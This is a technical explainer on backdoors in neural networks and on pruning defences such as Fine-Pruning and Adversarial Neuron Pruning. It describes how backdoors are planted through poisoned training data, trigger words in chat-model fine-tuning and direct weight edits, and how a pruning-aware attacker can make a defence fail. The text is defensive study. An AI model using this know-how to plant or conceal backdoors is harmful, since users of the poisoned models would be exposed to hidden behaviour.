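# Removing backdoors from neural networks by pruning neurons or circuit components

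## Backdoors, pruning and the measures of success

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. Without it the network behaves as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Pruning defences are meant to delete the parts of the network that produce the hidden behaviour and leave the rest working. In 2018 researchers tried this on image and speech classifiers by removing neurons that stayed inactive on ordinary inputs. More recently, researchers working on language models have looked for the backdoor's circuit, the subset of the model's components and connections that together produce the behaviour, and removed it.

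### How a backdoor gets into a model

A neural network computes its output with numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Someone who controls some of the examples can therefore partly control what the network learns. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this on a system that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and changed the label to "speed limit". The network trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images, so a customer who checked only the average would have noticed nothing wrong, although accuracy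 on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The team then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Chat models pick up backdoors from text in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (trained further) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired harmful questions containing added trigger words with harmful answers. The refusals help the attacker by teaching the model to answer harmful questions only when the trigger is present. After fine-tuning, the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even those containing a phrase close to it, but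 complied when the exact trigger appeared.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference. In a separate experiment on models trained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when given a trigger.

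An attacker with access to the weights can also change them directly. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) implanted backdoors in language models by editing a small subset of the weights, using only 15 examples. The technique seems to work less well on newer models. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, repeated it on a film-review task. The older GPT-2 gave the attacker's answer on 99.5% of triggered reviews, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave it on 60.7% of triggered reviews and 48.1% of reviews without the trigger.

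### The parts that a defender can remove

An image classifier like the one in *BadNets* passes a picture through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. "Neuron" in this literature usually means a whole channel. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), an early pruning defence, uses the word this way, so pruning one neuron removes one channel from the layer. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. This gave some reason to think that a few channels serve only the backdoor, and led to the idea of pruning dormant neurons, those whose average activation on clean inputs is zero or close to it.

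Chat models are transformers, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that then processes each token separately. Roughly:

stream after the layer = stream before + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

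A defender can remove a whole layer, an MLP, a single head, or one neuron inside an MLP. The shared stream also makes it possible to remove a single edge, which is the connection from one component's output to another's input. If one head's output reaches twenty later components, deleting one edge stops the output from reaching one of them, while the other nineteen still receive it.

Counts of removed parts are hard to compare across papers. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding circuits in chat models, counts every output of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those inside the attention heads. One per cent of its neurons is therefore a different quantity from one per cent of the channels in an image classifier.

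### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Researchers ablate a component to learn whether it matters, replacing its output with something uninformative and observing what changes. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops when the circuit is ablated, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else under study is ablated. Pruning makes a removal permanent, usually by setting the component's weights or output to zero. Many methods keep track of removals with a mask, which multiplies each component's weights or output by its own number, where 1 keeps the component and 0 removes it.

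Zero ablation replaces the output with zero at every token. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over some reference set of inputs; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. The difference is easiest to see if one splits a component's output on an input x into its average μ and its deviation δ(x), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

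output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), the part that varies with the input.

Suppose a head's output stays between 4.8 and 5.2. Mean ablation shifts it by at most 0.2. Zero ablation shifts it by about 5, so every later component that relies on a steady 5 receives a value that never occurred in training. The model may then fail because the constant is missing, even if the head carried no useful information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, under zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well. Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

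Mean ablation also depends on the reference set used to compute the average. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones. Its average over clean inputs is 0, so mean ablation and zero ablation are identical, and the choice between them usually makes little difference for dormant neurons. But if half the reference inputs contain the trigger, the average is 5, and mean ablation introduces half of the backdoor's signal on every clean input. A third option, resample ablation, replaces the component's output with its output on another input instead of a fixed constant.

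A small loss of performance after an ablation is also only weak evidence that the defender has found the right component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that removed the 144 attention heads of BERT, a 2018 language model, one at a time. Most of them contributed very little. Removing a few heads at random might therefore do little damage too, so a claim to have located a backdoor needs a comparison with random removal.

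### Why an attack success rate of zero proves nothing by itself

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger; for a classifier, this is its clean accuracy. A good removal lowers the ASR while preserving clean performance.

A hypothetical example shows why both measures are needed. A traffic-sign network has a backdoor that makes it classify stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs. The test set contains 300 clean pictures (100 for each of three kinds of sign) and 100 pictures of stop signs with the sticker.

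| Network | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits (ASR) | Stickered stop signs read as stop signs | Clean pictures read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 95 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| After a careful removal | 3 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 264 of 300 (88%) |
| After a destructive removal | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 300 (33%) |

The last network is useless because it answers "warning sign" to every picture, yet it has the best ASR of the three. The middle column is also worth reporting, since a user wants a stickered stop sign to be classified as a stop sign, and a low ASR does not guarantee that.

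A different formula for the attack success rate (ASR) gives the same result. When the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, Liu and colleagues define the ASR as 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs). On equal numbers of all three signs, the broken network gets a third right with or without the sticker, so its ASR is 1 − 33/33 = 0.

In practice, the attack success rate (ASR) can fall because the model has stopped working. Yu and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it refuse any request opening with a certain nonsense phrase. When they ran their removal method without one part of its training procedure, the ASR fell from 100% to 0%, but the model's score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 72.5% to 0%. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 25.9%, about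 what guessing gives. They rightly attribute the 0% ASR to model collapse. The mask in that run removed a reported 0.10% of neurons, compared with 0.42% in the version that worked, so even a small deletion can do serious damage.

An attack success rate of zero is not always the correct target either. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests before they were poisoned. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a lightly safeguarded chat model, complied with 84.5% of the requests as written and 83.2% with the trigger added. A defence that left a poisoned copy of this model at 83% could therefore have removed the backdoor completely. The fair comparison is with a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples or, if none is available, with the original model.

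Clean performance is harder to measure for a chat model than for a classifier, because no single accuracy covers everything the model does. Some papers report scores on tests such as GSM8k and MMLU, while others report perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text (lower is better). When Li and colleagues pruned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had backdoors for refusal, the average ASR fell from 84% to 27% and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 11.9. That is a substantial loss of performance, but it can't be converted into points lost on a mathematics test, so comparisons between papers that use different measures are rough.

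### What the defender knows

Researchers usually test a defence on a backdoor they planted themselves, so they know the trigger when they evaluate the result. The defender for whom the method is intended may know much less about the backdoor.

In *Fine-Pruning*, the defender is a customer who paid someone else to train a network and who holds some clean data for checking it. She can measure how far clean accuracy falls as she prunes, but she has no triggered inputs with which to measure the ASR, so she cannot tell when the backdoor is gone. Liu and colleagues have her stop when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount.

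A defender with more compute can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input pattern that reliably pushes the model towards one suspicious output. She can then estimate an ASR, but only for the pattern she found, which may differ from the attacker's real trigger. A writing style is presumably much harder to recover than a small patch in the corner of an image.

In the setting where the defender has the most information, they know the true trigger and have paired prompts. Each pair contains the same request with and without the trigger, along with the answer the model should give. Yu and colleagues assume this setting and use 100 examples to train their masks, so their method can optimise directly for the quantities the evaluation measures.

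These differences determine which results can be compared. If a method that had the trigger reaches an ASR of 1% and a method that had only clean data reaches 15%, the first is not necessarily better, because it solved an easier problem. A defender who knows the trigger also has simpler options, such as blocking inputs that contain it or fine-tuning the model to answer them normally, so removal methods should be compared with those as well. Someone who scores neurons on clean data but chooses how many to prune by looking at the ASR has also used the trigger, even without reporting it.

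### Three questions for any removal

One measure of success is how much the removal reduces performance on clean inputs. An average can hide a loss confined to one class or skill, as the speed-limit signs in *BadNets* show, so the result depends on how many classes and skills the researchers tested.

*Does the backdoor return after further training?* Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a model that switched from English to German when triggered, the ASR slowly fell. But a backdoor can also survive clean training. After Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their network on clean Swedish traffic signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy, which was 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on triggered ones. Relearning is a harsher test because the further training includes triggered examples. If the backdoor recovers quickly,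 this suggests that the removal disabled it but left much of it in the weights. However, a model that never had the backdoor can also learn it from few examples, so recovery counts as quick only if it is faster than an otherwise identical clean model learns the backdoor.

Locating a backdoor's circuit takes more work than pruning dormant neurons and often requires the trigger. To justify these demands, circuit methods have to remove more of the backdoor or do less damage to the model than pruning dormant neurons would with the same information.

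## Pruning neurons that clean inputs leave inactive: Fine-Pruning

In Fine-Pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, the defender first prunes the channels that stay inactive on clean inputs, then briefly trains the remaining network on clean data. The defender is a customer who outsourced the training and can read the network's activations and change its weights. The company that trained the network may have done anything beforehand, including adding poisoned examples, changing labels and setting weights by hand.

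Fine-Pruning depends on the assumption that training puts a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs do not use. A backdoored network has learned a second behaviour without getting noticeably worse at the first, so it presumably had capacity that the ordinary task did not need. The neurons in the traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger seemed to be this spare capacity. Gu and colleagues reasoned that amplifying those neurons would strengthen the attack with little effect on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser that they had backdoored themselves.

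### The procedure

The customer works through four steps:

1. She runs her clean examples through the network and records the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. She removes the channel with the lowest average and measures clean accuracy, then removes the next lowest, and so on.
3. She stops when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a limit she has chosen.
4. She fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

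The networks in the study use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect on behaviour.

Pruning proceeds in roughly three phases. The customer first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate (ASR). She then removes channels that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, she reaches channels that clean inputs use, and she stops pruning when clean accuracy drops.

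With only clean data, she can observe only the last of these changes. Channels that never respond and channels that respond only to the trigger both have an average activation of about zero on clean inputs, so she prunes until accuracy on clean data starts to fall.

The first three steps take little computation because the customer only has to run the network. Fine-tuning takes more, but far less than training from scratch. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the image network that Liu and colleagues adapted for speech, took under an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

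### Pruning alone on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoors. The face recogniser was trained on YouTube images of 1,283 people, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. The speech recogniser classified recordings of spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up, with "9" becoming "0". In the traffic-sign network, a Post-it note could cause any wrong output, so the ASR there is measured by comparing accuracy with and without the trigger.

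In all three networks, the ASR fell sharply once the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. In a layer of 256 channels, like the one in the speech network, that would be 174 to 210 channels. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point.

With the loss of clean accuracy limited to 4%, pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks immune, which is fair for the face recogniser but not for the traffic-sign network, where the attack still works about a third of the time.

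They give no particular reason for choosing 4%, and later users of the method have set other limits. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), for instance, allows a loss of 2.5% when it uses Fine-Pruning as a comparison method. A strict limit can stop the pruning before it reaches the backdoor, and the customer cannot tell whether this has happened.

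Liu and colleagues also report no comparison with random pruning, which would probably have lowered clean accuracy much earlier because it would have removed many active channels.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on clean data is a simpler defence that might make the network forget the backdoor, but a backdoor that runs entirely through dormant neurons can survive any amount of fine-tuning by gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean example, a small change to its weights doesn't affect the error, so training leaves them unchanged.

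Pruning removes those neurons first, and fine-tuning then restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning. The table below gives the ASR for the three backdoors, with clean accuracy in brackets. The starting ASRs differ by about a percentage point from those above because the paper gives slightly different figures in different places.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
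|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Speech | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |

The traffic-sign results fit the explanation best. Fine-tuning alone barely weakened the backdoor, but pruning alone reduced the attack success rate to 35%. On speech, pruning and fine-tuning each partly weakened the backdoor, and together they nearly eliminated it.

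Fine-tuning alone cut the face recogniser's ASR from 100% to 0%, which should not have happened if the sunglasses worked only through neurons that clean faces never activate. Some of the backdoor must have depended on weights that clean faces do use, perhaps in the layers after the last convolutional one. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this. Because fine-tuning was enough here, the evidence for pruning before fine-tuning comes from only two of the three tasks.

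The 28.8% ASR that remains for traffic signs looks worse than it is, because every mistake on a sign with a Post-it counts as a success for the attacker. The ASR and clean accuracy imply that the network classified under 1% of these signs correctly before the defence and about 62% afterwards. The trigger still had some effect, since the network classified 87.3% of clean signs correctly after the defence.

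The largest drop in accuracy on clean inputs was 0.2 percentage points, on speech, and accuracy on traffic signs rose. However, in a face recognition test with equal numbers of images of 1,283 people, each person accounts for less than 0.1% of the score. The model could therefore have stopped recognising one person entirely without a noticeable drop in overall accuracy.

### Separate and shared neurons: a toy example

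We can show when pruning by inactivity works using a network with one or two neurons. Suppose the network sorts pictures into classes A and B using two numbers. The first, x, measures the evidence that a picture belongs to class B, and is 0.1 for every A picture and 1 for every B picture. The second, t, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the network to classify A pictures with the trigger as B.

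In one design each number has its own neuron, and the network answers B when

ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(t) > 0.5

In another design a single neuron handles both numbers, and the network answers B when

ReLU(x + 2t) > 0.5

Before pruning, the two designs give the same total for each of these pictures:

| Picture | Total in both designs | Separate design without its second neuron | Shared design without its only neuron |
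|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 0.1, so A | 0.1, so A | 0, so A |
| Clean B | 1, so B | 1, so B | 0, so A |
| A with the trigger | 2.1, so B | 0.1, so A | 0, so A |

On equal numbers of clean A and B pictures, the neuron for x has an average activation of 0.55 and the neuron for t averages 0, so the customer prunes the neuron for t first. This removes the backdoor and keeps the answer to every clean picture correct, which is what Fine-Pruning is designed to do.

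The shared neuron also has an average of 0.55. Pruning it stops the attack but makes the network classify every picture as A. The customer's accuracy limit would stop her before she pruned it. She also couldn't find the problem by studying the activations on clean pictures more carefully, because t is 0 in those pictures and the shared neuron then outputs exactly what an ordinary neuron computing ReLU(x) would.

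A defender who had triggered pictures could identify the shared neuron immediately, because the trigger raises its output from 0.1 to 2.1. Later researchers call this difference between triggered and clean activations the trigger-activated change. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes it as an oracle measure, one that needs information an ordinary defender lacks.

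### An attacker who expects pruning

The shared neuron suggests how an attacker might defeat pruning, and Liu and colleagues tried this. In their pruning-aware attack, the attacker makes the ordinary behaviour and the backdoor use the same small set of channels, while the rest of the layer stays dormant on clean inputs. A customer who prunes the least active channels first removes many that contribute nothing. By the time she reaches the channels that carry the backdoor, she is also removing those the network needs for its ordinary behaviour.

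In the face recogniser, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on clean and triggered faces alike. The attack confined clean and triggered activity to about 15% of the layer in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network. When a backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs, the trigger may drive a neuron harder than clean inputs do, as in the toy example, or suppress neurons that clean inputs normally activate.

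Pruning alone then failed on all three tasks. For face recognition, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% when the ASR began to drop. For speech recognition, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. For traffic signs, the ASR stayed high even as pruning reduced clean accuracy.

The attacker lost little by doing this. Before any defence, the pruning-aware versions of the face and speech backdoors worked as well as the ordinary ones. For traffic signs, the pruning-aware version had an ASR of about 90% instead of 99%, and a clean accuracy of 82.0% instead of 84.9%.

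Fine-tuning can counter the pruning-aware attack because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training on clean data can change their weights. The next table gives the results against this attack in the same format as the previous table.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
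| Speech | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

That clean training *can* change these weights does not mean that it will remove the backdoor. Write the shared neuron of the toy example as ReLU(ax + bt), with a = 1 and b = 2, and let L be the error that training tries to reduce. When the neuron is active, the gradients are

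∂L/∂a = (∂L/∂s)·x and ∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂s)·t

where s is the neuron's output. On clean pictures t is 0, so the second gradient is 0 as well. Fine-tuning changes a but leaves b, the weight that makes the trigger work, at 2.

A real image has no separate input reserved for the trigger. Weights that detect a yellow square also respond a little to yellow flowers and the edges of other signs, so training on clean images can change those weights somewhat. Suppose a clean A picture has t = 0.3. Its total is 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the network wrongly answers B. With a kept at 1, training can correct this by lowering b to just under 1.33, but the real trigger keeps working until b falls to 0.4. Clean data may therefore weaken a backdoor without removing it, which is consistent with the 52% that survived fine-tuning on speech and the 42% on traffic signs.

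Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack. This is true for faces and roughly true for traffic signs, but on speech the attack success rate was 52% after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning. Their account of the pruning step does not explain this gap, since removing decoys that do nothing should not help. Perhaps the accuracy limit allows the defender to prune slightly past the decoys and into the shared channels, and fine-tuning then restores the ordinary behaviour there but not the backdoor.

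They also argue that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should use the ordinary backdoor instead of the pruning-aware one. The traffic-sign results support this, since the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 92% after fine-tuning and the pruning-aware one kept 42%. On speech, however, the pruning-aware attack did slightly better, with 52% against 44%. The defender should prune before fine-tuning in either case, because fine-pruning left an ASR no higher than fine-tuning did in all six cases, with almost no additional loss of accuracy.

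Fine-Pruning does not protect against an attacker who plans for both pruning and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find weights from which clean training leaves the backdoor in place. They suggest that adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning might help, since enough noise would amount to starting again from random weights. The low ASRs in the two tables were measured after further training on clean data, but the experiments did not test whether the network could relearn the backdoor.

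### Networks without separate backdoor neurons

Several later studies found that backdoors can share neurons with ordinary behaviour even when the attacker has not deliberately arranged it. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), by a team that included all three Fine-Pruning authors, describes several backdoored image networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning those neurons caused large losses of clean accuracy that retraining could not recover.

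The team dropped the pruning step and instead retrained the whole network on clean images with some pixels replaced by random values, using as high a learning rate as clean accuracy allowed. This lowered the ASR to between about 0% and 43%, depending on the backdoor. To reach 0% to 3%, they had to collect suspicious inputs after the network went into use and learn the trigger from those, so this defender knows considerably more than the customer in Fine-Pruning.

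#### Intrusion detection

Liu and colleagues had tested only convolutional networks with ReLU and warned that other designs might behave differently. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues tried the defence on a multilayer perceptron that separates attacks from normal internet traffic. The network had five layers of 512 neurons, and its inputs were summary figures for each connection, such as duration, packet sizes and time-to-live (TTL) values. The TTL is a counter in every packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. All the packets in a normal connection usually start with the same TTL, so the researchers used a change of one in the first packet's TTL as the trigger. On each of two public datasets, the backdoored network classified at least 99.8% of triggered attacks as normal traffic, and its accuracy on clean data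 was about 99% or higher.

Pruning by average activation did not remove the backdoor at all, whether Bachl and colleagues pruned the first layer, the last layer or all layers. Pruning too many neurons only reduced accuracy on normal data. They then tried several variations to see whether something peculiar to their set-up explained the failure, but the backdoor remained in all of them. They ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, checked whether dropout (switching off random neurons during training) was responsible, and reversed the backdoor so that it made normal traffic look like an attack.

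To see why, Bachl and colleagues calculated the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. If the dormancy assumption were correct, the neurons pruned first would correlate strongly with the trigger and later ones would not. They found no such pattern. Many neurons had intermediate correlations, which they take as a sign that most neurons served both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

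Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only a little, and only after more training than the original network had needed. The toy example suggests a reason. This trigger has inputs of its own, and one of them, the variation in TTL within a connection, was zero in all but 7 of the more than 2 million connections in one dataset and all but 965 of the more than 2.3 million in the other. Clean training would therefore barely change the weights on that input. The researchers tried many combinations of pruning and fine-tuning, but only removing part of the first layer noticeably weakened the backdoor after one round of fine-tuning, mainly on one dataset. They suspect that this worked because the trigger was so simple, and they do not regard it as a reliable defence.

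The same idea worked much better on random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean validation data used least. On one dataset, the backdoor's success approached zero, and accuracy stayed well above 99% even with 90% of the leaves gone. On the other, about 30% of the backdoor's success remained, which they attribute to the normal connections in that dataset whose TTL also varies. Pruning may suit trees better because inputs with different test results end at different leaves, so inputs with a rare trigger can easily reach leaves that no other inputs use, whereas one neuron in a neural network can contribute to many answers.

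#### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A shared neuron is an even bigger obstacle if the unwanted behaviour comes from the ordinary training data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for patterns that would push normally trained networks towards a chosen answer. These weaknesses are not backdoors in the strict sense, because nobody planted them, but an attacker could exploit them in the same way. On 20 networks that classify small photographs, the small patches they found worked on 88% of images on average.

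They then applied Fine-Pruning to these networks, keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%, and searched for new patterns. New patches worked as well on the pruned networks as the earlier patches had on the originals. Patterns that altered the style of the whole image were slightly less effective than before. The experiment shows that a pruned network can remain easy to manipulate through features that it learned from clean data and still needs. It does not show that any particular trigger survived, because Tao and colleagues computed the new patterns after pruning.

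#### Spiking networks

A more recent failure involves spiking neural networks, whose neurons add up their input over time and send a pulse only when the total crosses a threshold. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on recordings from cameras that register each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate, timed event. Their trigger changes the timing of events but not their number at each pixel. The attack is also "clean-label", meaning that the attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels, so checking the labels does not expose the attack.

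The researchers tested pruning on six combinations of dataset and network design, training each three times. They ranked the neurons in the last spiking layer before the output by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings, removed the least active first, and stopped once clean accuracy fell by 4 points. The attack success rate did not change in three of the combinations. In the others it fell by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two largest drops, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.27, varied too much between training runs to be reliable.

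Riaño and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that clean-label poisoning does not edit the weights directly, which they say forces the network to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean inputs. The lack of direct edits cannot explain the failure by itself, because the ordinary backdoors in Fine-Pruning also came from poisoned examples, and pruning worked on those. A more likely cause is that every poisoned recording also contains a genuine example of the target class, so the network learns the trigger and the normal features of that class together. The researchers do not report which neurons the trigger activates, so both explanations remain hypotheses.

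They also left out fine-tuning because they expected it to restore accuracy but not to remove a backdoor that pruning had missed. Yet Liu and colleagues relied on fine-tuning for this situation, in which clean inputs and the trigger use the same neurons, and it reduced the ASR on all three of their tasks. The experiments on spiking networks are therefore good evidence against pruning inactive neurons, but they do not test the full defence.

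Whether a backdoor has its own components may also depend on the behaviour the attacker wants. *ToxScreen* (2026) removed attention heads or MLP layers from chat models. A backdoor that suppressed refusals deteriorated faster than the models' general ability, but one that steered the sentiment of answers persisted, and sometimes grew stronger, as the models got worse.

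## Pruning neurons that are sensitive to perturbation: Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by how active they are on clean inputs, so it can miss a backdoor neuron that clean inputs also use. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) instead measured how much harm a small change to a neuron's weights can do. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), requires access to the weights and a small set of correctly labelled clean images, but the defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's target label.

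### Backdoored networks fail towards the attacker's label

Wu and Wang trained three copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They left one copy clean and gave each of the other two a backdoor that made it classify images containing a trigger as "plane". One trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, as in *BadNets*, and the other was a pattern that varied from image to image.

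They then changed the networks instead of the images. They multiplied each neuron's weights by a number close to 1, and did the same to its bias, the constant added to its weighted input. They chose these numbers using gradient steps to increase the error on clean images as much as possible.

All three networks made more mistakes as the allowed change grew, but the backdoored ones made more than the clean one at every size of change. In most of their mistakes, the backdoored networks classified the image as "plane", although none of the images contained a trigger. The clean network's mistakes were not concentrated on "plane".

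Class imbalance does not account for the effect. Poisoning had relabelled 5% of the images in each of the other classes as planes, so the checkerboard network had trained on 7,250 images labelled "plane" and only 4,750 from each other class. To test whether this mattered, Wu and Wang trained another clean network on the same proportions, using extra genuine planes. Under perturbation, its error rate was almost the same as that of the ordinary clean network, and it predicted "plane" much less often than the backdoored network did.

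### The objective

ANP looks for a set of neurons whose removal leaves the network accurate on clean images even when someone perturbs its weights in the worst way. Wu and Wang write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over m of [ α · L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

- w and b are the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed throughout.
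- L is the classification loss on the clean images, which is low when the network gives the correct labels with confidence.
- m is the mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron's number multiplies all of that neuron's weights.
- δ and ξ are the perturbations of the weights and biases, again with one number of each kind per neuron.
- ε is the perturbation budget. Every entry of δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε.
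- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary clean loss counts against loss under perturbation.

The defender solves it approximately by repeating a short loop:

1. She starts with every mask value at 1 and draws random perturbations within the budget.
2. She moves the perturbations one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips them to the budget.
3. She moves the mask one gradient step in the direction that lowers the whole objective, and clips it to between 0 and 1.
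4. After 2,000 rounds of steps 2 and 3, with fresh random perturbations each time, she sets the weights of every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 to zero and restores the others to full strength.

Wu and Wang keep the biases of pruned neurons to avoid extra harm to clean accuracy. By default, they set ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel and would cancel the perturbation. In those networks, ANP perturbs and masks the scale and shift of the normalisation layer instead.

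ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred images can be enough when the defender fits values for neurons instead of weights.

### One neuron worked through

In a network that tells cats from planes, one neuron might serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. On a clean cat picture, the neuron's weighted input is 0.8 and its bias is 0.2, so it outputs 1. The network adds three times this output to the score for "plane". The rest of the network puts "cat" ahead by 4, so "cat" wins by 4 − 3 = 1. The trigger raises the weighted input to 2.8 and the output to 3, so "plane" wins by 9 − 4 = 5.

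With ε = 0.4, the worst perturbation of this neuron is δ = ξ = 0.4. Its output on the clean cat becomes 1.4 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.2 = 1.4, and "plane" wins by 0.2 with no trigger in the picture. For two labels the loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the margin of the correct label. It rises from 0.31 to 0.80, so with the mask at 1 the objective is

0.2 × 0.31 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.70

With the neuron's mask set to 0, only the bias remains, so the output is 0.2 and "cat" wins by 3.4. The worst perturbation raises the output to 0.4 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.6, and "cat" still wins by 2.2. The losses without and with this perturbation are 0.03 and 0.11, and the objective falls to about 0.09. Training therefore pushes the mask down, and the defender prunes the neuron. The trigger can no longer change the neuron's output, so a cat with the trigger is again classified as "cat", by a margin of 3.4.

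In practice the loss is an average over images of every class. If the network relied on this neuron to recognise planes, removing it would raise the loss on images of planes, and its mask value might stay high.

### Why the neuron need not be dormant

Wu and Wang explain the effect by assuming, as Liu and colleagues do, that a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean images. They argue that larger weights or a larger bias can activate it without the trigger. But the method doesn't depend on this assumption, as shown by the example, where the neuron outputs 1 on a clean image of a cat.

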